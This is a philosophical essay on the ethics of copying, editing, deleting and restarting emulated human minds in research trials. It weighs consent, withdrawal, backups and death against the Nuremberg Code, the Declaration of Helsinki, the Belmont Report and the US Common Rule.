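Sandberg describes "partial deaths" that do not seem as bad as ordinary ones, such as when an emulation risks its life, dies, and returns from a backup without its most recent memories. Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) gives the example of Shriya, an AI person who dies in a parachuting accident, returns from a backup made five months earlier, and has to retake her knitting course. If her last backup were ten years old, she would lose more, and if it dated from when she was five, the accident would be much more like death. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel calls the resulting choice the "Death Dilemma". We can either keep a sharp line between life and death and accept that death loses much of its moral significance, or preserve that significance by treating death as a matter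 of degree.

Parfit's conclusion is harder to accept when someone causes the death on purpose. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) imagines "faxing" a traveller to Mars and asks whether it would be right to dispose of the original with a quick, painless gunshot. Parfit's argument may comfort a traveller who is going to die anyway, but it doesn't justify shooting one who wants to live. Likewise, a copy might lose very little by Parfit's standards and still object to being deleted. Whether the volunteer could agree to the deletion beforehand is a separate question.

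### Deletion as killing

Bradley and Saad count deletion among the wrongs that OpenMind does to Emma. They allow that a person might survive having their memory erased, or even splitting in two, but OpenMind routinely deletes copies entirely. In their view, this plausibly destroys many distinct persons, and destroying a person is usually a serious wrong unless there is a special excuse, such as self-defence.

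OpenMind might claim self-defence, because an emulation with dangerous goals could threaten humanity. Bradley and Saad give three replies. Many of the copies OpenMind destroys are too confused to threaten anyone. The later, more capable ones pose no immediate threat, so deleting them is like assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could lead to a catastrophe if misused. Finally, if Emma is more dangerous than any scientist, that is because OpenMind created her knowing the risk.

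The working-memory team would have an even weaker case for deleting a variant in self-defence. If an edit turned the variant against people, pausing it would stop it just as effectively, and self-defence doesn't justify killing an attacker who is already unconscious.

Bradley and Saad's view is most convincing for the ten-year copy, which has a separate life by any standard. How convincing the view is for the one-minute copy depends on whether a second future for almost the same person is worth as much as a future for someone else.

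### How much a duplicate life is worth

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that Alice is 21 and terminally ill, and that researchers can scan her brain and let her live out a good life as an emulation. They can run N identical copies of that life, or run one life each for N different people who are as admirable as Alice and would be as happy. The emulations never learn of one another and don't affect the outside world. If each life has value V and values add up, both options are worth NV. The researchers should then choose the N Alices, because one scan is cheaper than many.

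Kent finds this hard to accept and distinguishes two alternatives. "Replication inferiority" is the view that N Alices are worth less than N different people, and "replication futility" is the stronger view that they are worth no more than one Alice. One argument for futility is that repeating her life adds nothing for Alice. Another is that there may be no fact about how many lives are running. If someone split every wire in a computer lengthwise, it would be hard to say whether one program was running or two.

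Bostrom and Shulman take the opposite view, that two runs contain twice as much experience as one. Kent relies partly on intuition. If someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be grateful, but hardly more so on hearing that the same year would also run on other machines. He admits that one common reason for valuing extra copies less does not apply. People enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first because they have tired of oranges, but no Alice has lived her life before.

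Kent argues that if exact duplicates add little, near-duplicates must too, because a life would hardly change in value if one pixel of its visual field were briefly the wrong shade. He asks for a general rule but does not supply one. A simple possibility is

value of N copies = V × (1 + (N − 1)d),

where d measures how different the copies' lives are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as strangers' lives). If d is 0, the result is replication futility, and if d is 1, every copy counts in full. Twenty copies with a d of 0.05 are worth 1.95 lives. Deleting one of them loses a twentieth of a life, but deleting the last one loses a whole life.

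This doesn't help the working-memory team much. The team learns nothing from a second run identical to the first, so it wants its runs to differ. It is looking for the one variant in 50 that breaks down while the others thrive, and those lives are not near-duplicates. Kent also discusses only good lives. If replication futility applied to suffering, a thousand identical months of terror would be no worse than one, which is much harder to believe than his claim about Alice.

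Kent warns against applying such a measure to people alive today, because it could give someone an excuse to value a disfavoured group less. He suggests treating any two living people as infinitely different.

### Whether being copyable changes the wrong

Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion about the last copy without assuming anything about consciousness. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. This principle explains why murdering someone, hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria are wrong. It also makes deleting the last copy of an emulation equivalent to murder. If other copies exist, he considers deletion "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore what was lost.

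He suggests that emulations might have a different moral status from humans because it may be physically impossible to copy a human brain exactly, in which case every human death would destroy something irreplaceable. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he still bases human specialness partly on the possibility that nobody can clone or rewind our minds.

Aaronson's rule protects the ten-year copy because no other copy has its memories of those years. It protects a failed variant much less, because it is based on what the world would lose. A variant that has spent its only month in confusion may have produced few thoughts that anyone else would miss, but it might badly want to recover. Bradley and Saad are concerned with what the variant itself would lose.

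Giving irreplaceability so much weight could also create a new kind of inequality. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either two humans or two AI persons with seven-month-old backups. Saving the humans seems right. But if irreplaceable people always get priority, in hospitals as well as fires, AI persons will never have fully equal rights.

### What a promise to restart is worth

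A team that isn't sure whether deletion counts as killing could store every variant and promise to restart it later. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg raised this option for emulations whose lives are not worth experiencing. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that developers could preserve copies of early AI systems and compensate them once society no longer needs such strict safety measures.

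The value of the promise depends on the chance that the file survives and that someone then restarts it. If the file has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each year, it has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of lasting a century. If the chance that someone then restarts it is even, the variant has about an 18 per cent chance of being run again. Those odds are a good deal better than deletion offers, but much worse than most people would expect from a promise.

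Under the definition Chomanski adopts, one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something that only the other can provide and the other is free to withhold it. This closely fits a stored variant, which needs someone to run it and can't ask them to. The variant becomes less vulnerable if more independent parties can run it. Suppose three organisations each hold a copy of the file, each has a 1 per cent chance of losing its copy in any year, and the others replace a lost copy by the end of the year. The variant would be lost only if all three lost their copies in the same year, which has a one in a million chance if their failures are independent. A war or a change in the law could still affect all three. Adding holders also increases the number of people who could secretly run the variant and mistreat it.

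Someone also has to pay for storage and restarts. Schwitzgebel asks whether the public should subsidise backups for AI persons who can't afford them. For test variants, the money could come from an outside fund that also pays for lifelong care. Storing a file is probably cheap compared with running it, so the team could be tempted to promise restarts it can't afford. Giving all 4,000 variants from the first round another 50 subjective years each would take 200,000 subject-years.

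Restarting a damaged variant can also be unkind, because it would wake up in the same distress. The team should normally wait until it has a treatment. The variant wouldn't experience the wait, and a treatment that doesn't exist now might exist in fifty years. But if nobody finds one, or someone cruel gets hold of the file, the variant may be worse off than if the team had deleted it. On the deprivation account, deletion takes nothing good from a variant whose future would contain only misery. Bradley and Saad call a version of this argument OpenMind's most promising defence of its deletions. They point out that it can't be part of a general defence of how OpenMind treats Emma, because it relies on the other harms being so bad that she is better off dead.

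They also object that backups reduce the risk of wrongfully destroying minds only by wrongfully creating more of them. They ask how OpenMind would decide when to make a backup, and what would stop it from eventually destroying the backups. If the team saved each variant once a day for a month, 4,000 variants would produce about 120,000 files, and the team could not have a duty to give every file a life.

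This objection can be partly answered. A saved file that has never run separately has had no experiences of its own, so making one does not yet create another person. If the team keeps a variant's final state, it can delete the daily backups without taking anything from the variant, because the final state continues from all of them. The team would then owe a restart to at most one file per run. That still leaves 4,000 files after the first round, and the team can reduce that number only by running fewer variants. If it can restart only 500, it should not create more than 500.

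## Applying the Nuremberg, Helsinki and Belmont principles to emulated people

Every human variant in the working-memory trials would begin as a copy of a competent adult. Most of the rules doctors already follow when they experiment on competent adults go back to the Nuremberg Code (1947), the Declaration of Helsinki (1964) and the Belmont Report (1979).

### The three documents

From December 1946 to August 1947, American judges in Nuremberg tried people accused of crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. According to *Nuremberg Code Establishes the Principle of Informed Consent*, they acquitted seven defendants and convicted sixteen, seven of whom they sentenced to hang. The judges accepted that some experiments on people are ethical, and their verdict listed ten conditions for them, now called *The Nuremberg Code*. The first is the subject's voluntary consent,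 which they called "absolutely essential". The other nine cover the purpose of an experiment, its risks and how scientists conduct it.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) is the medical profession's own statement of principles. The association has revised it several times, most recently in October 2024. Unlike the Nuremberg Code, it requires an independent committee to approve each study in advance. It also states that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of participants.

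The Belmont Report of 1979 came from a commission that Congress created in 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor black men and withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the project. The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefit over harm. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

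### Consent and the freedom to stop

Under the Nuremberg Code, subjects must choose to take part without force, fraud or deceit, and must know the experiment's purpose, length and hazards. The team would have to state the length in subjective time. A variant would remember the volunteer agreeing to the trial, but it is disputed whether one person's agreement can bind a copy.

The ban on deceit would be much harder to keep. To find out whether an edit has weakened a variant's loyalties or its ability to cope with grief, the team might fake a death in the family or hide from the variant that it is being tested. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold some facts, but only if the study needs it, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell subjects the truth afterwards where appropriate. US regulations define minimal risk as no greater than the risks people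 ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine tests. Convincing someone that his daughter has died is well beyond that, and a variant that the team deletes straight after the test never learns that she is alive. Researchers must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully, so a variant could ruin the test by asking whether it was in one.

A programme that relied on such tests would break the consent rule thousands of times. Bradley and Saad also think Emma cannot give informed consent, because the company has to deceive her so thoroughly. They add that people rightly demand stronger evidence of consent when a procedure harms one person to benefit another, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger.

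Even if a research team never lied to a copy, the copy could still feel pressured to consent. The Declaration of Helsinki tells researchers to be especially careful with anyone who depends on them, and to have an independent person ask for consent. The Belmont Report raises a similar concern about prisoners, who may volunteer for research only because prison leaves them few other choices. A copy depends on the team for its surroundings, its company and its continued experience. If it believes it will be deleted unless it joins the trial, its consent means very little. Someone independent of the team would have to ask for consent and be able to offer the copy an alternative to both the trial and deletion.

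The Nuremberg Code lets subjects end an experiment when continuing seems impossible to them, and the Declaration of Helsinki now lets them withdraw at any time without reprisal. An edit might damage a variant's ability to use this right, but there is no reason to think the variant loses the right. Deleting every variant that withdrew would be one of the most severe reprisals possible.

The Nuremberg Code also requires the scientist in charge to stop an experiment that is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. The team would have to leave much of this to its monitoring software. The World Medical Association holds that responsibility for protecting participants always rests with the researchers, so the team would still be responsible if its software missed a variant's distress.

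### Animal work, suffering and injury

The Nuremberg Code requires scientists to base an experiment on animal results and on knowledge of the problem under study. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires adequate laboratory work but animal experiments only "as appropriate", so tests on isolated circuits could replace some tests on emulated mice. Researchers could do the required earlier tests for gross damage, but hardly for changes in temper or honesty.

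The duty to avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering applies unchanged to emulated people. The team would have to do more than a hospital to meet it, because how much suffering is necessary depends on what else the researchers could do. A hospital often can't detect distress within a second or halt a patient's experience at once. If the team could do both, but ran 20 copies together when it could have run them in small groups first, it would cause unnecessary suffering.

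The Nuremberg Code's fifth condition is the most restrictive for a large programme. It forbids any experiment where there is reason in advance to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, except perhaps where the experimenting physicians are themselves subjects. In the running example, 136 candidate edits get through the mouse trials, and 24 of them would harm a person. Any single edit is therefore probably harmless, but the team has reason to believe in advance that testing them all would cause harm.

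It makes more sense to apply the condition to the risk each subject faces, because a ban on any programme in which somebody will probably be hurt would also rule out very large vaccine trials. Suppose a harmful edit disables half the variants that receive it. The first copy to try a new edit then has about a 9 per cent chance (24/136 × 0.5) of being disabled. If the team tests each edit on progressively larger groups and abandons it at the first such injury, about 31 of roughly 2,300 variants are disabled, or 1.4 per cent. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve either level of risk for healthy people with no medical need for the treatment. The later safety test, which aims to show a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, is easier to defend.

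If deletion is a kind of death, the team would know before each run that the subject was going to die, because it had scheduled the deletion. The condition would then forbid the run, however harmless the edit. To comply, the team would have to keep its variants running, or store them with a credible prospect of restarting them.

### How much the importance of the work can justify

The Nuremberg Code limits the risk of an experiment to what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. This is one of ten conditions, and the other nine still apply even if someone thinks that enhanced emulations could prevent an AI catastrophe and that very large risks are therefore warranted. The Belmont Report accepts that benefits to other people can sometimes be enough to justify the risks to subjects, provided that researchers protect the subjects' rights, but it rules out brutal or inhumane treatment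 altogether. The Declaration of Helsinki holds that its principles still apply in a public health emergency. Under all three documents, high stakes can justify asking volunteers to accept more danger. Whether stakes could ever be high enough to justify setting the documents aside is a separate moral question.

Each experiment's importance should also be judged separately from that of the whole strategy. Most of the 200 candidates will never be used, and a poorly designed trial of one of them contributes almost nothing to AI safety, even if the strategy as a whole might contribute a lot.

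### Choosing subjects and reviewing trials

The Belmont Report notes that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on public wards served as research subjects while private patients got most of the benefit. It asks reviewers to check whether researchers are choosing people because they are easily available, in a compromised position or easy to manipulate. Copies would be more easily available than any previous research subjects. The team might also find that one volunteer's copies complained less than the others' and start using them for the most unpleasant experiments, which is the kind of selection reviewers are meant to catch.

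The World Medical Association allows research on an especially vulnerable group only if the research answers the group's own health needs, the group stands to benefit, and either researchers can't do the work with less vulnerable people or leaving the group out would worsen its disadvantages. The team could argue that it has no other subjects, since nobody can make this edit in a living brain. It would struggle to meet the other two conditions, because a better memory isn't a health need and a variant that exists for a month gains little from an edit that other copies will enjoy for years.

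Choosing among copies of the same volunteer is simpler than choosing subjects in medicine. The copies are identical until the edit, so none has a better claim to avoid the 9 per cent risk of going first, and a lottery would be fair.

Independent review would need new procedures. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a committee must approve the protocol before the study begins and approve every later amendment, and it can suspend the study. An emulation team could adjust an edit and try again within the hour, but it would have to pause the edited emulations while the committee considered each change. The committee could instead approve a range of adjustments in advance, with fixed rules for stopping, as long as the range wasn't so broad that it covered anything the team might try. The declaration also requires committees to include at least one member of the public and to understand local circumstances,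 which could be a reason to appoint an emulated person.

### What the law covers

The Common Rule is the main US regulation based on the Belmont Report. It requires an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), to approve studies that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A computer model is not a living individual in any ordinary legal sense, so researchers who experiment only on models normally need no ethics review.

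The person scanned would not count as a human subject either, because present methods can scan only a dead brain. The team could therefore run thousands of copies of a dead volunteer without having any human subjects.

If a future scanner left the volunteer alive, the scan would be private information about a living individual, so the rule would apply, but it would protect only the original. The board would ask whether the study might reveal the volunteer's secrets, but it wouldn't have to ask whether the copies were in pain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that research on information that isn't identifiable falls outside the rule, and that a genome sequence without a name attached doesn't count as identifiable. The team would struggle to use that exemption, because a working emulation would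 know its own name and so could be identified.

A review board might use the provision for "broad consent." Since 2019, researchers have been able to ask people for this consent to store their identifiable information and use it in later studies. For those studies, the board checks only that the new work falls within the consent and that the researchers protect privacy. The drafters had blood samples and medical records in mind, but read literally, the provision would let a team edit and run copies of a living volunteer who had signed a form about data storage.

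Agencies could close part of the gap without a new law. The Common Rule allows the head of a federal department to apply its requirements to classes of research that it doesn't otherwise cover, if the department conducts, supports or regulates them. A department could therefore require any emulation study it funds to treat the emulations as subjects. The requirement wouldn't cover a private company that had no federal funding and wasn't subject to federal regulation. The rule also excludes authorised operations in support of defence and other national security missions, and a government racing to control advanced AI might well describe its emulation project as such an operation.

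Bradley and Saad worry that researchers already simulate diseased brains without much ethical reflection. They cite a study of Parkinson's disease that, in their words, recognises no limitations on virtual interventions. The published version, *Simulated brain networks reflecting progression of Parkinson's disease* (Jung, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024), contrasts surgery on living patients, which doctors may perform only for good therapeutic reasons, with simulated networks, which "have no such limitations". It mentions virtual operations that cut the connection between the brain's hemispheres or remove tissue to treat epilepsy.

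The remark is reasonable for this model. Jung and colleagues divided each brain into 82 or 114 regions and used a few equations to represent the average activity of each region. They then adjusted two settings, the strength of the connections and the delay along them, until the simulated networks best separated 60 patients from 51 healthy people or tracked how severe the patients' symptoms were. No part of the model represents a single neuron, let alone a patient's memories. Bradley and Saad are right that the remark comes without any discussion of ethics, but the model raised few ethical questions. The danger is that the law doesn't specify when the remark stops being true, and a researcher could repeat it about an emulated person without breaking the Common Rule.

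### Who could consent for a new digital mind

In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposes a way to bring digital minds under the existing system. A mind can't consent to the experiment that creates it, but parents may consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, who can't consent either. Rothblatt argues that a review board or a guardian could do the same for a digital mind, as long as they put the mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success.

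Rothblatt would also build the mind in stages. Engineers would develop its reasoning, then its emotions, and then the memories of the person it copies, keeping these parts separate so that nobody was there to feel anything. They would need approval before connecting the parts. The first approval might cover a small part of the mind for a very short time, as a drug company starts with a tiny dose. If the instruments showed a serious problem, the engineers would put the mind to sleep.

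Rothblatt describes consenting for others as one of the purposes of a review board. Under the Common Rule, the board decides whether a study may go ahead, and a separate "legally authorized representative" consents for a subject who can't. The representative can be a court or another body, so a legislature could give the job to a committee, but it should not be the committee that approves the research. Under the Belmont Report, the person who speaks for a subject should understand the subject's situation, act in the subject's interest and be able to watch the research and withdraw the subject. A board that also has to weigh the value of the study can't be relied on to do that.

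A conscientious guardian would have to refuse the working-memory trials. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a representative may enrol someone who can't consent only if the research is likely to benefit that person or involves minimal risk and burden. The trials meet neither condition, because they carry a 9 per cent chance of disablement and are meant to improve other people's memories. Most of the variants don't need a guardian anyway. Unlike a newborn, a copy of an adult volunteer can discuss a trial as soon as it starts running, and the declaration forbids enrolling people capable of consent unless they freely agree. Guardians would be more useful for minds that, like early Emma, weren't competent to begin with, and for variants that an edit has left too confused to decide. Even then, under the declaration, researchers should respect the subject's refusal.

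The staged awakening may be less gentle than it sounds. A small dose of a drug usually does less than a large one, but a variant with its fear connected and most of its memories missing could be worse off than a complete person. Rothblatt also relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that pain without a self to feel it is not real suffering, and applies this to most animals. Anyone who thinks that mice suffer will want approval to be required long before the last connection is made.

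Rothblatt argues that if a copy and its living original are one person, the original's consent is enough to experiment on the copy, just as it is for plastic surgery. The argument depends on a claim about identity that many philosophers reject, and it is least plausible when the copy asks to leave a trial that the original no longer remembers.

Rothblatt expects that the first digital minds will have little or no formal protection, because regulators will see "just code" until such minds have argued their case in interviews and courtrooms. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, wants to settle the ethics before the technology matures. Its *Ethics Framework* covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation is developing it with a journal club on consciousness and invites public comment. The framework is closer to the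 Belmont Report than to the Common Rule, because it offers principles for safety review and accountability that the foundation cannot force companies to follow. But the US government later based its research regulations on the Belmont Report's principles.

### Do rules for mortal patients fit minds that can be copied?

A developer might object that these are the wrong rules for emulations. The judges at Nuremberg were thinking of people with one body and one life, whose injuries no one could undo. If a trial goes badly, the team can restart an emulated volunteer from a backup.

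Imagining that doctors could restore any human patient from a backup helps show how far this objection goes. Some rules would at least become looser. The absolute bar on expected death makes most sense if death takes away everything a person has, but a one-minute-old copy whose original is alive may lose very little. The requirement to approve each amendment separately assumes that experiments move slowly. A committee could reasonably revise both rules for emulations.

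The rules on consent, deceit, withdrawal and fair selection would still matter, because they don't depend on the harm being permanent. If every man in the Tuskegee study had later recovered fully, the researchers would still have treated sick people as material by withholding treatment to keep a project going. The rule against unnecessary suffering doesn't depend on mortality either, since restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo the distress a variant has already felt.

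The ability to copy emulated people also removes a safeguard that the three documents did not need to provide. A doctor who needs 3,000 subjects has to persuade 3,000 people, and most will refuse if the trial is frightening enough. This limits the size of a dangerous programme even without a rule. An emulation team could instead copy one willing volunteer as many times as its computers allow. The Nuremberg Code sets conditions for each experiment but doesn't limit how many subjects a programme may use, and a committee that reviewed one edit at a time could approve 200 defensible trials without considering their combined size. For emulations, the committee would have to approve a limit on subject-years for the whole programme and refuse further runs once the team reached it.

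## Whether a person can consent for their copies

Before the scan, a volunteer for the working-memory trials would sign a form allowing the team to copy, edit and test her emulation. Every copy would remember signing it. The argument for relying on her signature is short:

1. A competent person may accept risks for her future self.
2. Each copy continues the person who signed.
3. So the consent she gives before copying binds every copy.

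Rothblatt holds a strong version of the premise that each copy continues the volunteer. The IEET article that compares copying with plastic surgery also argues that a copy's consciousness is an expansion of an existing one. On this view, the person who asked for the copy would be the one who feels any pain or fear.

### Accepting a risk without giving up the right to refuse

People accept risks for their future selves whenever they have an operation or take up climbing. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, even if the person regrets it twenty years later. This reasoning is less secure when the risk is a change in the person. White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, notes that deep brain stimulation has renewed interest in questions of identity because it may alter a patient's personality. Editing an emulated brain could alter personality much more.

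Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives the example of a man who signs up for a tooth operation and changes his mind beforehand. He is obviously the person who signed, but his signature gave the dentist permission that he can withdraw. The dentist has to follow his latest wish, because operating anyway would be forced treatment.

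The volunteer's consent might therefore allow the team to begin experimenting on every copy without a new signature, yet not oblige any copy to continue. To conclude that the copies must continue, the team would also have to assume that people can sign away the right to withdraw that the Declaration of Helsinki gives them.

### One person becomes many

Philosophers usually discuss the difficulty with the premise about copies through a case by David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people wake with his character and apparent memories of his life. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) considers three descriptions of what happens to the man.

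He might not survive, but people have survived with half a brain, so he would presumably have survived if the surgeons had moved one half and destroyed the other. "How could a double success be a failure?" He might survive as one of the two people, but they are exactly alike at first, so nothing could make him one rather than the other. Or he might survive as both, but then one man would be two people who could live at opposite ends of the earth and not recognise each other if they met.

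Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even if he is identical to neither. He compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles a person's years of life as death. The only difference is that in division the two sets of years run at the same time. Parfit (1993) restates the point in terms of logic, saying that what matters in survival can link one person to two different people, although one person can't be identical with both.

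Copying a file is a cleaner version of the same case, with 3,000 successors instead of two. How much the volunteer's signed consent counts depends on how we describe these successors.

One possibility is that the copies are the original. The philosopher David Lewis made sense of this, in Parfit's summary, by saying that a person who divides in two was two people all along, who shared every stage of their lives until the division. On that view, 3,000 people shared the signature on the form. Each consented personally, which is as much as the team could hope for, but each can also withdraw personally. On Rothblatt's view, the copies are one person in many places. If copy 17 refuses and copy 18 agrees, that person has done both at once, so the dentist's rule of following the latest wish doesn't help. The sensible reading is still that the team may test copy 18 but not copy 17, just as a patient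 who agrees to lose one tooth and refuses to lose another has agreed to one extraction.

If the copies are new people, as the biological view of identity implies, the volunteer has consented on someone else's behalf. On that view, a person lasts as long as one living organism does, and an emulation doesn't continue any organism's life. Her consent is then roughly like a blood donor's. It lets the team use material that came from her, but it can't settle what the team may do to the people it makes from that material.

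On Parfit's own view, the relations that matter, such as memory, intention and character, mostly hold by degree. The volunteer has a reason to care about each copy much as she cares about her own future, so she is a better spokesperson for a copy in its first minute than any stranger, but a worse one as the copy changes. Parfit later illustrated this with a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise to hold him to it. Years later he asks her to release him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she remains bound if what matters is an unbroken chain of psychological links, but perhaps not if what matters is how strongly the older man is connected to the younger one.

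A research team that had promised to ignore a copy's later objections would be in a similar position to the wife, but she only has to give away her husband's land, while the team would have to experiment on the person who was objecting.

Specialists disagree about which description is right. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, and 73 per cent at least leaned towards calling emulation genuine revival. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, in which 40 per cent thought the traveller dies and 35 per cent thought the traveller survives. Some supporters of emulation believe that every branch is immediately a distinct person, while others think identity lies mainly in memories, so that deleting a branch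 might be acceptable if its memories persist.

A copy may withdraw under any of the three descriptions, so the team doesn't have to choose between them to settle that question. The choice does matter for a copy that has said nothing yet. If the copy is the volunteer, her consent still applies, but if it is someone new, nobody with the authority to consent has done so. Asking every copy before its trial run is the only policy that works in both cases.

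### Expecting to wake as one of 3,000

Suppose the edit seriously harms 1 copy in 1,000, and the team plans to test it on 3,000 copies of one volunteer. The team could tell her that each copy has a 0.1 per cent risk of serious harm, which many people would accept for a worthwhile cause. It could also tell her that it expects three copies to be seriously harmed, and that there is about a 95 per cent chance of seriously harming at least one.

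Both descriptions are accurate. The lower figure would be her own risk if she were going to wake as exactly one of the copies without knowing which. If Parfit is right, no hidden fact decides which copy she will be, so she shouldn't treat that figure as her own risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who divides into two people, both of whom face a painful tooth operation straight afterwards, and says she should be as concerned as if the pain were going to be hers. By the same reasoning, the volunteer should care about all three harmed copies, and also about the 2,997 others.

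She could then think of the trial as 15,000 years of life, of which about 15 are very bad if the harm lasts throughout a run. She would expect the same proportion from a single five-year run with a 1 in 1,000 risk. If she would choose the single run for the life it offers, 3,000 runs give her no new reason to refuse. If five years of memory tests would be barely worth living through, the extra runs add about 15 years of misery and very little good for her copies, so the case for signing rests on what the trial does for other people.

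The proportion also doesn't show who has the bad years. Like any failed variant, the three harmed copies gain nothing from the pleasant lives of the rest, so if the copies are different people, the volunteer can't just average over them. She should imagine the worst run in detail and ask whether she would accept it, and what the team has promised to do for the copy that lives through it.

If the scan leaves the person alive, she might consent too readily because she expects to walk out of the building while someone else takes the tests. Every copy would remember expecting this and then find itself in the simulation. The team should therefore write the consent form for a reader who will wake up there.

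### Directives, Ulysses contracts and parents

Medicine already lets people make some decisions for a later self or for someone else. An advance directive gives instructions for a time when the patient can no longer decide. The usual example is Margo, who has dementia and seems perfectly happy. Suppose that when she was well, she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed severe dementia, and that she now catches pneumonia.

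The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished "experiential" interests from "critical" interests in living by one's values. *Consent for others* explains that a person feels experiential interests in the present moment. A sunny afternoon serves an experiential interest, while avoiding an end one considers undignified serves a critical one. Because Margo can no longer form or revise critical interests, Dworkin thought doctors should act on her earlier ones.

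The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed with Dworkin. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative* (Dale, 2021) traces Dworkin's position to Locke and Mill, and Dresser's to Hume and Bentham, who gave more weight to present experience. Dresser also took seriously the possibility that severe dementia leaves a different person in Margo's place, in which case someone else wrote the directive. Others reach a similar conclusion without claiming that Margo has become a different person. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that Margo's remaining capacity to value things should count, and Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) argue that large psychological changes can make earlier wishes obsolete.

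Neither side of this debate gives a team grounds to overrule a newly woken copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that directives are for patients who have lost the capacity to decide, and that doctors must defer to patients who still have it. An unedited copy can reason as well as the volunteer could. Dworkin's argument might apply later, to a variant whose edit has destroyed its judgement. Even then, Margo asks doctors to withhold treatment for the sake of her own idea of a good life, whereas the volunteer would be asking researchers to proceed for the sake of other people.

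Ulysses contracts are a closer analogy because they override a refusal. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore his pleas. Some people with recurring mental illness would like to make a similar arrangement while they are well, so that doctors can treat them during a relapse even if they object. The case for such contracts is that the illness distorts the refusal, the treatment is for the patient's own good, and the patient will probably recover and live with the result. But when a copy refuses before its edit, no illness is distorting its refusal. The trial is also mainly for the benefit of others, and if the team deletes the copy afterwards, it will not be there to live with the result.

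Parents consent for people who have never been able to decide for themselves, partly by creating them. Bradley and Saad contrast this with OpenMind's creation of Emma. Parents can have a child whom they will love and whose happiness they will promote for its own sake, while OpenMind creates Emma for what she can do and can foresee harms that are mostly not for her benefit. A volunteer might love her copies, but she would still create them to be tested. Parental authority also shrinks as a child grows up, and her copies would be adults from the start.

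### The copy that refuses

A copy may refuse to take part when it wakes and learns that it is the test subject. The team might reply that the volunteer signed only a minute ago from the copy's perspective, that nothing has changed since then, and that people should keep their word.

However, the volunteer knew only that some copies would take the tests, while this copy now knows that it is one of them. A soldier who agrees to draw lots for a dangerous mission learns something similar when he draws the short straw, and many people would say that he ought to go. That reasoning is strongest when everyone in the draw ran the same risk. It is weaker if the volunteer is alive and at home, because only her copies have to keep the promise she made.

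A copy who refuses the experiment may still owe something. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of one mind could share rights and responsibilities, just as we hold a person responsible for what an earlier self did. If the volunteer took a fee, perhaps she and her copies should return part of it. But that debt doesn't entitle researchers to edit the copy's brain. Someone who promises to donate a kidney and then backs out may have behaved badly, but a surgeon still may not take the kidney. The copy's refusal therefore overrides the original's consent for that copy, whether or not the copy is right to refuse.

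Copies from one checkpoint will tend to answer alike, so if the first refuses after a fair explanation, the team has good reason to expect the second to refuse too. Refusals would also add to the number of copies the team has to run. If 10 per cent refused, the team would have to start about 3,333 copies to get 3,000 subjects, leaving 333 people who wanted no part in the trial. Giving each of them 50 subjective years would take 16,650 subject-years, more than the 15,000 in the safety test itself.

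### Respecting a yes or searching for one

The team could avoid most refusals by choosing volunteers who are enthusiastic about emulation. One of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents remarked that a faithful emulation of such a person would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical reservations would probably be unhappy to learn that they were emulated. Choosing enthusiasts seems kind, and ordinary medical trials also include only people who agreed to take part.

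The team could go further by waking one copy, explaining everything, and saving a new checkpoint if it agrees. All 3,000 subjects would then start from that checkpoint and remember consenting while knowing they were copies. This is much better than a signature from before the scan, provided each subject can still withdraw.

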